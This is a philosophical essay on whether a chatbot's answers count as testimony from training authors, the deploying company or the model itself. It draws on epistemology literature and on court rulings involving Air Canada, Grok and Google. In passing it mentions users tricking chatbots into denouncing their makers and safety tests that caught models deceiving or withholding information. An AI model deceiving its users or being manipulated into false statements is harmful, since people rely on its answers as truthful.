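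The philosopher K. Brad Wray objected to this favourable picture, arguing that Wikipedia's testimony is a flawed source of knowledge. He thinks science can weed out mistakes without anyone in charge, because scientists face consequences for them through peer review and their reputations. He thinks Wikipedia lacks such a mechanism, because its editors face few or no consequences and are prone to practical jokes. His objection does not rule out Tollefsen's claim that the editors of a mature entry can testify together.

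The editors can do so because they work on the same text. Each can see what the others have written, undo it, and argue about the wording on a discussion page until they settle on a version. The training authors had no common text, since a cardiologist, a wine merchant and a novelist wrote separately for different readers, and a developer later collected their work. Tollefsen's verdict on immature entries doesn't fit a chatbot's paragraph either, because those entries have main authors who wrote the sentences.

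Some training text is the work of real groups, such as mature Wikipedia entries and expert committee reports. If a model closely repeats one of these, its answer may well carry the testimony of the editors or the committee, but not that of the other training authors.

### The training authors under Tollefsen's conditions

Suppose the chatbot answers the question about wine by writing that moderate drinking probably does not protect the heart. Under Tollefsen's definition of group testimony, this is the training authors' testimony only if they intend, as a group, to convey it. But the training authors include programmers, novelists, advertisers and people quarrelling on forums, who share no aim, and many wrote before language models existed. A cardiologist who wrote a web page about alcohol did intend to inform people, but only her own readers, about her own claim.

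People who disagree can still form a common intention if they have a way of reaching a decision, as the geneticists of 1956 did. The training authors have no meeting, vote or editor to settle what they jointly say about wine. The training that developers apply to their texts reduces their disagreement to one paragraph, but the authors never adopted it as a way of deciding.

Tollefsen also requires a spokesperson or a written document. A model acting as spokesperson would have to make the claim because the training authors want it to, or at least because they don't object to its speaking for them. But its answer depends on its weights, the prompt and the operator's instructions, and would be the same whatever the authors wished. Treating the answer as a document looks more promising, because the group then only has to refrain from objecting to how the document conveys the claim. The training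 authors meet that condition, since none of them has objected to a paragraph that has only just appeared on one user's screen.

But this silence counts for little, because nobody can object to a paragraph they haven't seen, which is one of Lackey's reasons for rejecting conditions of this kind. And if a cardiologist did see the paragraph and complained, she would be speaking for herself, since the training authors have no way of objecting as a group. Mary's fellow protesters could hear what she was saying and contradict her, so their silence amounted to consent and gave her the authority to speak for them.

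Finally, the claim has to be made in the right social and normative context, and others have to take the group to have given its assurance. A journalist who wrote a column about red wine in 2009 was writing for newspaper readers, not advising a stranger with high blood pressure in a private chat. A user who believes the paragraph probably takes it as the chatbot's word, or as nobody's, and it would be odd for them to feel that the people who wrote the training text had vouched for it.

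The training authors don't meet Lackey's standards for group assertion either. They have not coordinated their acts, as the stranded tourists did, or authorised anyone to speak for them. In her closest example, an automated system put together a committee's report. She denies that the committee asserted the report's conclusion, and the training authors have an even weaker case because, unlike the committee's members, they don't belong to a real group.

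### A summary of individual testimonies

A defender of this view can say instead that the training authors testify as individuals, not as a group. When a medical journalist writes that most cardiologists now doubt the benefits of wine, readers learn from many cardiologists who may never have met. Perhaps a recalled answer summarises separate testimonies in the same way. This would fit both the summative account and Evans's view that a model draws on many human answers at once rather than imitating any single person. The idea is convincing for simple facts that many people have stated. Thousands of authors have written that Paris is the capital of France, meaning to inform their readers, and the model passes that information on.

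The training authors could still be speaking through the model when its wording is new, just as readers learn from an original author through a translator's new sentences. Some philosophers hold that newly generated text gets its meaning from the human texts behind it, a view Brett Reynolds discusses in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. But a new sentence is harder to attribute to the training authors when it makes a claim that none of them made.

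Blending can produce claims that none of the authors hold. Suppose one study finds fewer heart attacks among people who have a glass a day, a guideline warns people over sixty-five to cut down, and a columnist prefers red wine to beer. A model could combine these into the advice that a daily glass of red wine is good for healthy people under sixty-five. All the authors contributed to this advice, but all of them might reject it. Similarly, if half the authors recommend no alcohol and half recommend two glasses, an answer that averages their views recommends one glass, which none of them recommended. The Norwegian police service had a policy for combining its experts' judgements, but no one gave the columnist and the guideline writers roles in a common task.

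A summary also has to reflect how its sources used the claims in them. The sentence "wine protects the heart" might appear on a cardiologist's page that goes on to refute it, in a character's dialogue in a novel, or in a trial report that the journal later retracted. A reader can't rely on any of these as testimony. A model can often learn such differences from the surrounding words, but its answer doesn't show which kind of sentence it came from. Reynolds predicts that training on text will preserve general patterns in how people write about a subject more consistently than who said what, exact quotations, or the defeaters that go with a claim. A model could still sometimes reproduce a particular quotation or name correctly, but the prediction implies that it could handle a well-documented subject competently and still invent the references a reader would need to check it.

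Post-training adds content that the summary view can't easily explain, such as the stock denial of consciousness that Šekrst traced. A rater who prefers one response to another has not vouched for the claims in it. This is a problem for a defender who might count raters as further testifiers because Farrell and colleagues include them among the people a user is dealing with. Reynolds stresses that ratings correct a model towards what raters approve of, which may be confidence, agreement or a plausible explanation. Ratings correct it towards the truth only where the raters' judgement draws on something like records or test results. Developers can also correct a model against an independent standard, such as an automatic proof checker or a set of software tests, but a proof checker's verdict is not testimony.

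The idea of a summary fits retrieved answers better. If the chatbot finds three pages about alcohol and accurately reports the contents of each, the user learns from the people who wrote those pages. But their words reached the answer through the search and may never have been in the training text. So even a perfect retrieved answer gives little support to the view that the *training* authors are speaking.

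### Inheriting testimony without the standing to give it

Reynolds's position explains both the appeal of the summary view and its failures. Testimony ordinarily involves someone who asserts a claim and takes responsibility for it, and a hearer who trusts that person under shared norms. A model trained on text acquires what such exchanges have produced, but not the standing of the people who took part. The cardiologist took responsibility towards her readers for what she wrote, but that responsibility does not extend to a paragraph generated years later by a model whose training data included her page.

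Inherited text can still give some support to an answer if the people behind it corrected one another against the facts, because the effects of those corrections can survive in the model. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. He considers the statement that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, the logs, reference standards and later checks can expose a mistake. If a model that works only from text produces the same sentence because such figures are typical of laboratory reports, those checks played no part, even if the figure is right. Most training text lies somewhere between these two cases. Text doesn't gain this support just because humans wrote it. Propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those of a scientific literature, although its writers were constrained by an audience's response or a party's demands.

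Derivative answerability also stops at the end of training. If researchers discover tomorrow that a trial of moderate drinking was faulty, an answer recalled from training can't reflect the discovery, though a retrieved answer can if the search finds the correction and the model uses it.

How much the missing standing matters depends on what one requires of testimony. On Fricker's trust view it is decisive, because no training author has made an agreement with the user. Lackey's hearer testimony requires less. In her example, a historian learns from a diarist who did not intend to inform anyone, and many of the training authors did at least perform acts of communication. But the historian reads the diarist's own sentence and knows whose diary it is, while the chatbot's user reads a new sentence derived from many others. The comparison therefore holds only as far as the new sentence preserves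 something that the training authors put forward as true. How often that happens is an empirical question. Reynolds proposes experiments to test the prediction about what survives training, but does not report results from real systems.

### Answers that no one had given before

When a model derives an answer, it can reach a claim that nobody wrote. Even the weekly total of 196 grams of alcohol might be an example. A defender of this view could reply that the sum is trivial and that the authors effectively stated it, but that reply doesn't work for recent results in mathematics.

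On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, itself closed under addition and scaling, that the operator maps into itself. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, there is always a nonzero vector that the operator only rescales, and the line through it is invariant. A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions, but lengths and angles still make sense in it. Mathematicians had asked since the 1930s whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

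Claude's paper proves that the answer is no, by constructing an operator *T* on the space ℓ² for which

*T*(*M*) ⊆ *M* only if *M* = {0} or *M* = ℓ²,

where *M* is any closed subspace. As the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the operator is the limit of a sequence of operators built from larger and larger finite-dimensional blocks. The proof supposes that *T* has an invariant subspace of the forbidden kind and derives a contradiction.

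Mathematicians had written a good deal about the invariant subspace problem, and some had claimed the opposite of Claude's result. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the invariant subspace always exists, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville independently published papers that also claimed a positive answer. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the computer version of Claude's proof through three proof-checking programs, all of which accepted it, and notes that the 2023 claims contradict it. Anyone who relied on the published proofs would have got the wrong answer.

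Human writing did contribute to the result, since Claude needed the field's definitions and standard techniques. The blog reports that on 5 November, nine days before completing the proof, Claude also read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which are invariant under every operator that commutes with *T*. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI's result did not contain the answer. According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, Claude took from it the general idea of assembling an operator from blocks and added a new way for the blocks to interact. The earlier authors are like a teacher whose student later proves a theorem, in that the teacher has not testified to the theorem even if the teacher's lessons were indispensable.

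If people testified to everything that follows from what they write, testimony would no longer have anything to do with what they tell one another. Claude's theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians have accepted for about a century, so they would have been testifying to it all along. Enflo would have testified to it in 2023 while publishing a paper that claimed the opposite.

Another example is from July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old proposal about when one polynomial map can undo another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a conjecture as something mathematicians believe to be true but have not proved, so this answer also went against prevailing opinion. In a post about another of Claude's mathematical results, updated in August 2026, Anthropic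 reports that Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and needed encouraging prompts. The company suggests that training text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI may have been the cause. If that guess is right, the training authors' testimony counted against the answer the model finally gave.

These results also limit the cultural technology view, because they are innovation and not imitation in the terms that Yiu and colleagues used in 2023. A defender could point out that Yiu and colleagues tied innovation to contact with the external world, and that mathematics is a special case because one can check a proof without observing anything. Reynolds treats mathematics as an exception for this reason. The view could therefore still hold for questions about wine and the heart, where new knowledge needs new observations, but it no longer describes everything that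 models do.

The training authors can reasonably count as the source of a recalled answer when it repeats, without distortion, something that many of them presented as information. Even then, the user receives their separate testimonies second-hand, and the authors do not speak as a group. The view fails for claims that arise only from blending or post-training, and for derived answers whose conclusions nobody had asserted. For a retrieved answer, credit belongs to the people who wrote the pages the search found.

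## The view that the company speaks through the model

The company behind the chatbot, unlike the people who wrote the training text, offered to answer a stranger's question about wine. It built a product for answering questions, put its name on it and invited the public to ask.

The company also has far more control over the answer than any training author. Its staff decide which pages to collect, discard or repeat, choose the example dialogues, instruct the raters, and often write the system prompt. The stock denial of consciousness that Šekrst traced came almost entirely from dialogues the company hand-picked, so if anyone is speaking in that answer, it is the company. Companies also advertise their chatbots as sources of information. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects some of these descriptions. Microsoft likened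 its Bing chatbot to a research assistant and promised users "an actual answer". A company can also answer for what its product tells people, because users can complain to it and courts can give it orders.

A chatbot's paragraph is more like an unsigned newspaper editorial, which readers ordinarily treat as the newspaper's own view, than like a medical textbook. A textbook has an author, and readers take it as that author's word even though the publisher, like the chatbot's company, selects, edits and advertises the text and can be sued.

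### The chatbot as a spokesperson

On Lackey's account, a company asserts something through a spokesperson who intends to convey it, has authority over that range of topics, and acts as the company's representative. Authority is the easiest condition for a chatbot to meet, because the company grants it by putting the chatbot in front of the public, and nobody else has to agree. The chatbot would still have authority to answer medical questions if half the engineers objected, just as Jane kept hers when police officers rejected her appointment. It would also keep its authority if users refused to regard a program as anyone's representative, as Jane did when the townspeople ignored her.

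A spokesperson doesn't have to belong to the group either. A philosophy department can have an outside lawyer speak for it, and Lackey remarks that a clerk whom the Supreme Court hires does not become a member of the Court. The company also doesn't need to have a particular speaker in mind. In one of Lackey's examples, Philip Morris expects Maria to make Monday's statement, but she is ill and Terrence makes it instead, and the statement is still the company's. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter which of its models a company uses to answer a question.

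A spokesperson speaks for a company only on subjects within her remit. If Philip Morris appoints her to speak about the safety of smoking and she announces that the company's favourite film is *Citizen Kane*, she speaks only for herself. Similarly, an airline's customer-service chatbot plausibly has authority over fares and baggage, so if it gives a passenger an opinion on red wine and heart disease, that opinion is not the airline's. The limits of a general chatbot's authority are harder to identify, because the company invites questions about everything. If its remit is unlimited, the company makes assertions on every subject, and many of them contradict one another, since the same question can get different answers. People contradict themselves too, but when someone points it out, they are expected to withdraw one of the claims. It seems more natural to think that the chatbot's remit covers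 only the company's own products and policies, and that an answer about wine falls outside it.

Lackey's distinction between bad and rogue spokespersons also seems useful. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy resembles the bad spokesperson, who didn't listen at board meetings, and the company has to retract the mistake. A chatbot that a user has tricked into denouncing its maker looks more like the rogue, whose words the company can disavow. But the human spokesperson is a rogue because she aims to expose the company, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has aims at all.

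### What stands in the way

Nobody at the company has considered the model's paragraph about wine and the heart. For Lackey, this alone doesn't rule out that the company is speaking, since a spokesperson could speak for Philip Morris about disease X when nobody there had heard of it. But that spokesperson was extrapolating from the company's official view of smoking. An airline's chatbot can reflect the airline's refund policy, whereas the maker of a general chatbot usually has no view about wine and the heart for the chatbot to reflect.

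The spokesperson must intend to convey the information, and this condition is a bigger obstacle to the view. Lackey denied for this reason that a committee asserts the report its automated system compiles, and a chatbot's answer looks much like that report. Defenders of the view could either credit the model itself with intentions, which would make it a candidate for speaker in its own right, or point to the company's staff, who intend users to take whatever the chatbot produces as information, without having a particular answer in mind.

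Such a general intention may sometimes be enough. When a departure board shows that the 9.14 is six minutes late, software has calculated the delay and no employee intended to convey it. Passengers would still say that the railway told them, which suggests that Lackey's condition is too strict for automated statements. But the railway knows what kinds of statement the board can display and intends to vouch for all of them. A chatbot's maker can't foresee what statements its product will generate, and usually says that it doesn't vouch for them.

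Wachter and colleagues collected typical company warnings in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Google told users to double-check Gemini's responses, and Microsoft asked Bing users to check the facts before acting on its answers. The companies could still be asserting something despite these warnings, just as a weather forecaster who admits that she may be wrong has still made a forecast. Lackey also thinks groups shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by denying that they testified.

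A disclaimer can matter if it changes what a reasonable reader takes the words to be, as the label "satire" does. A general warning attached to every answer is weaker, because readers can't tell from it which sentences to doubt. Such a warning counts for more on Fricker's trust view, because a company that declines to vouch for its answers has not given the commitment that would make it an informant rather than just a source of information.

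### Courts in Canada and Germany

Courts have already considered whose statement a chatbot's answer is. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while booking flights. It replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within that period and was refused.

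Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". On 14 February 2024 he held that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. He found that the chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website rather than as a spokesperson, and held the airline responsible for information on the site whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

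German courts have come closer to treating the statement as the company's own. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that the German campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI presented nothing to the contrary. On 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court provisionally barred xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg 2025). The court rejected the argument that users discount what a chatbot posts, noting that Grok described its own statements as based on facts. It held xAI responsible for the posts as operator of the account, and found that xAI had in any case made them its own by presenting them there.

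The fullest reasoning so far is in LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May. A publishing house and a related company had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's own autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It connected the publishers with dubious businesses, though none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited did not mention the publishers at all.

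Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could follow the links and check. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording, structure and advice, and contained claims found nowhere in its sources. It noted that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges added that users' ability to check a claim does not excuse whoever makes it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. They also observed that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them.

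The Munich judges were also concerned that limiting Google's responsibility might leave the publishers without a remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as highly unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Connor of Deutsche Welle reported that Google would appeal. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

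### Defamation suits in the United States

American plaintiffs generally also have to show that the company was at fault. In the first case to reach a ruling, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed it.

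The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his suit against Google over 22 statements that its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether Google was liable. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and she declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what users had seen. She also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion.

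Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Since Google is an institution, he must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. He relies partly on complaints he sent to Google's legal department before the statements appeared, and partly on an "admission" by the chatbot that Google had engineered it to damage people its executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles out this second theory as sensational. If the chatbot were Google's spokesperson, the admission would be Google's. Adams instead treated the chatbot as a possible insider that might be able to examine its own programming and report on it accurately. Google asked the court to disregard the admission and infer that manipulative prompts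 had produced it, but she declined to do so before the parties had gathered evidence.

No court has yet ruled on the substance of another suit. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota in March 2025 because an AI Overview contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts and Wolf River wants more than $100 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

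Section 230, a federal statute, also bears on who counts as the speaker, because it prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) notes the long debate about how this applies to social media feeds, but regards AI Overviews as a much simpler case. This may be because, as the Munich court observed, the false claims appeared in none of the sources, so no one else had provided them.

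### Being liable without having spoken

A company can be liable for a statement that it never asserted. An employer may have to pay for an accident caused by its delivery driver, and the German rule that the Munich court applied does not require the defendant to be at fault. The judges called the overview Google's own statement, but several of their reasons concern who should bear the consequences. Google controlled the system and could check the result, and the publishers would otherwise have had no remedy. These are good reasons to hold Google liable for the overview, whether or not anyone asserted anything.

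Conversely, a company can escape liability for something it did say. Walters lost partly because the journalist didn't believe the summary, but on Lackey's view a company has still testified even if the jurors distrust its spokesperson. Lackey also holds that a company can assert something that none of its members has thought about, whereas to prove actual malice, Starbuck has to find particular people at Google with a guilty state of mind.

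The rulings strongly support the claim that companies are responsible for their chatbots' answers, but give much weaker support to the claim that the companies are speaking through them. The second claim is most convincing when a company has a position and has set up the chatbot to convey it, as with a refund policy or an answer that staff scripted. For the paragraph about wine, the company seems more accurately described as the supplier of a source of information, with a supplier's duty to take care.

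### A legal duty to tell the truth

If the paragraph about wine is wrong, it defames nobody, and a user who paid nothing and suffered no obvious loss has little to sue over. Wachter and colleagues want the law to cover such errors. They call them careless speech, meaning confident and plausible output that contains subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. The term draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a claim is true. Wachter and colleagues think careless speech can do great harm even if no single answer does much, because many such answers together degrade what a society knows and make it more uniform.

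They surveyed European law and found few duties to tell the truth, most of which apply only to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They propose a new duty for companies that provide general-purpose models, and for commercial applications built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, bring their models closer to the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on a plural and representative range of sources. They see the most promising legal precedent in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, though normally only once it knew of them. The Munich court has since treated AI Overviews more strictly than autocomplete, reasoning that an overview formulates an answer while autocomplete only suggests a question.

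One reply is that companies could not comply. Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, and the judges answered that it had offered nothing to support this. The argument is stronger against a general duty of truth. Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites, but there is no list of correct answers to every question. Wachter and colleagues concede that eliminating errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth. Where cardiologists disagree, a company afraid of penalties might have its chatbot recite official guidance or refuse to answer. Users would then see fewer views, the opposite of what the proposal intends.

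The proposal withstands this reply if the duty concerns how companies build and test their models, not whether each sentence is true. The duty then resembles the reasonable care that Air Canada failed to take, but it also covers statements that harm no one in particular. The claim behind the proposal is too broad, though. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model's true answers are an accident of probability and human feedback. That doesn't describe a proof that a model constructs and a proof checker accepts, although it remains a reasonable worry about an answer on wine that the model recalls.

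### Businesses that deploy another company's model

Many chatbots on shops' and banks' websites run on a model that another company trained. Lackey's account easily accommodates this arrangement, since the business is like a company that hires a spokesperson from an agency. When the chatbot describes the business's own prices or policies, the statement belongs to the business, not to the company that trained the model. The law seems to point the same way. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal did not need to know this to decide the case. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

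The Munich reasoning is harder to apply here. Google both offered the AI and controlled its algorithms, whereas here the business offers the chatbot and the developer controls the training, so a court might hold either or both responsible. The business and the developer can also influence the answer in conflicting ways. Lackey imagines that she and her husband each hire a lawyer to represent her in a lawsuit, neither knowing that the other has done so. One lawyer announces that she will settle, and the other announces that she won't. They have to resolve the conflict before anyone can tell what she has asserted. Similarly, an airline might instruct its chatbot, through the system prompt, to refuse late refunds, while the developer's training has made the chatbot so accommodating that it promises one. The passenger sees a single answer on the airline's website and cannot know about the conflict.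 A contract may let the airline recover its costs from the developer, but it gives the airline no obvious defense against the passenger's claim.

A business in this position has reason to keep its chatbot to topics on which it has a policy, and to test the answers against that policy. Linking to the right page is not enough, as the Air Canada case shows. The business also needs a working way to receive complaints. When the Munich publishers' lawyers first emailed Google, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. The court counted both of the lawyers' messages as notice, and held it against Google that it had still not compared the overview with its sources.

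## The views that the model itself speaks, or that no one does

If neither the training authors nor the company asserts what the chatbot wrote about wine and the heart, then either the model asserts it or nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an assertion as a claim about how things are. The definition does not specify what kinds of thing can make such a claim, and philosophers who agree about how chatbots work still disagree about whether chatbots can.

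Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, traces this to three assumptions: that testifiers intend to deliver their testimony, that they can be held to standards of rationality and responsibility, and that they can be trusted, not merely relied on. Freiman thinks chatbots meet none of these conditions, because they have no intentions, people blame a program's makers or users when it gives false information, and a user whom a chatbot misleads is inconvenienced but not betrayed, having relied on it rather than trusted it.

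### AI-testimony

Freiman doesn't want to overturn these assumptions. He looks instead for a new category for what people learn from machines that talk. In 2023 he proposed "technology-based beliefs", which resemble beliefs from a thermometer in having a non-human source and beliefs from testimony in having a source that uses sentences. A year later, Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, turned to the sentences themselves and called them AI-testimony. He was building on "quasi-testimony", a notion that he and Boaz Miller had introduced earlier without developing it. On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a claim by AI-testimony if:

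1. the AI's output states the claim, or the person can infer the claim from it;
2. an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
3. the person experiences the output in much the same way as a human's testimony to the same claim;
4. the claim is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from its owner's brother, because the message is the brother's testimony. Helen, a Covid chatbot, meets the condition because it could look up and report the latest number of vaccine doses given worldwide, in a sentence that nobody had composed or decided to send. The paragraph about wine also meets it, if it is true. The third condition is a matter of degree, and a humanoid robot that speaks in a calm voice meets it more fully than a chat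 window does.

The definition has a gap, because it requires the claim to be true but doesn't require the AI to be reliable. If a chatbot invented a figure for the risk of heart disease that happened to be right, the user would know it under this definition. But Wilma doesn't seem to gain knowledge when Fred makes up a story that turns out to be true.

Freiman's account of AI-testimony also treats the model as less of a speaker than the name suggests. He assigns responsibility for the output to the people and institutions behind the model, and leaves open how to divide it among them. He rejects the view that the training authors testify as a group, partly because they didn't intend to and partly because he thinks this view would obscure the responsibility of the engineers and companies. He wants a new term because he thinks "testimony" should remain a word for what people do. Better models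 don't affect that reason, though some of his supporting evidence is out of date. For example, Freiman and Miller had argued that machines could not understand puns or humour, but the leading chatbots now can.

### Testimony without an intention

Lackey's notion of hearer testimony offers a more direct way to count the chatbot's answer as testimony, because it doesn't require the speaker to intend anything. If a user reasonably takes the paragraph about wine as information, as a historian does with a private diary, the paragraph is testimony.

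Lackey does not draw this conclusion herself. Freiman points out that Lackey thinks people acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals. Hearer testimony also requires an act of communication, which in the diarist's case was writing the diary. A defender of machine testimony therefore has to drop the restriction to persons and count generating text as an act of communication.

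Christopher Green argues for dropping the restriction. He says that the beliefs a hearer gets from machines and from people can have the same content and the same standing as knowledge, draw on the same abilities, and feel the same to her, so a separate category is unnecessary. Freiman replies that treating the two alike risks crediting machines with intentions and responsibility. This reply seems weak, because Green compares what happens in hearers and need not claim anything about what happens in the machine. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), Weng Hong also defends AI testimony outright and argues that the notion of quasi-testimony is unnecessary.

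Green's argument depends on the premise that the hearer's side of the exchange settles whether something is testimony, regardless of how capable the model is. Billy Wheeler proposes a criterion based on capability, under which a machine can testify if it can deceive or withhold information as the situation demands. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had this ability. Safety researchers have since caught models doing both in tests, so some current chatbots would probably meet Wheeler's criterion.

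### Whether a model can assert

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being able to assert anything. The first is that the entity's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are meant to describe how things are. A base model fails this requirement because its function is to continue a text, and a false continuation can be as good as a true one. Butlin and Viebahn think a model may pass if developers have fine-tuned it for correctness or "groundedness", roughly agreement with its sources.

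The second requirement is that the agents who deal with the entity can impose sanctions on it. Butlin and Viebahn derive this from the idea that asserting is a social practice with norms, and norms need some way of holding people to them. If a doctor keeps giving careless advice about alcohol, her patients can rebuke her and stop believing her, and she has reason to care if they do. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even fine-tuned models do not meet this requirement.

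The first requirement has become easier to meet since they wrote, because developers now reward models for answers that pass software tests or proof checkers. It is less clear whether the second, on which the argument depends, has also become easier to meet. Users can rate an answer badly, which may affect later training, and a defender of chatbot assertion could call that a sanction. But the training produces a different model, perhaps months later, and it is hard to see how adjusting the weights holds the original model to account. A user can also cancel a subscription, but then the company bears the loss.

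Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf, as a shop might use a chatbot to state its returns policy. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers on the subject similarly assign responsibility for a chatbot's utterances to its owners. The paper objects that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without attributing the utterances to the chatbots themselves. If so, we must either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, or deny that they really speak and be left without words for what they do. The paper favours the first option. But the way people naturally describe a conversation is weak evidence about who is responsible for it, since people also naturally argue with satnavs, which aren't responsible for what they say.

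*Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong reasons for and against the thesis that current chatbots make assertions. It proposes a middle position, that they are "proto-assertors", whose utterances fall short of full assertion. This fits the mixed result of applying Butlin and Viebahn's requirements to chatbots, but it doesn't tell a user how much less to trust a proto-assertion than an assertion.

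### Treating models as if they testified

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, argues that new terms do little to answer people's questions about AI, such as which of two chatbots to believe. Bell also thinks Freiman's definition of AI-testimony leaves out interesting cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it as her own. Her professor recognises it as machine-written but learns something from it about Soviet media. Because a person selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

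Bell proposes that philosophers reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, much as a chemist can reason about molecules using balls and sticks. Bell adapts three conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The human and the AI must share some observable features. In the human case, those features must produce or ground the property of interest, such as deserving deference. There must also be no known difference between the human and the AI that would break this connection.

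Bell sees Amber Ross's argument as an example of his method, because Ross transfers a result about people to machines based on features they share. Ross starts from Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert, which are that the layperson hasn't done the expert's reasoning, couldn't do it, and can't assess the evidence. Ross adapts these into minimum conditions for deferring to an opaque AI. They require that neither humans nor more transparent models have done the task on the same scale, that transparent models can't practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

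The same method suggests how to choose between two chatbots that disagree about wine. We judge human experts by their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks the same criteria apply to chatbots because they indicate who is likely to be right, regardless of the differences between humans and AIs. This seems correct for track records but doubtful for agreement, since chatbots that learned from much the same web pages may agree because they share a mistake.

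Bell's last condition also leaves open whether a chatbot's lack of sincerity matters. On Lackey's statement view, it makes no difference as long as the chatbot's statements are reliable, but on Miranda Fricker's trust view, it removes one of the hearer's reasons for belief. Anyone using Bell's method must choose between these views before they can tell whether the analogy holds.

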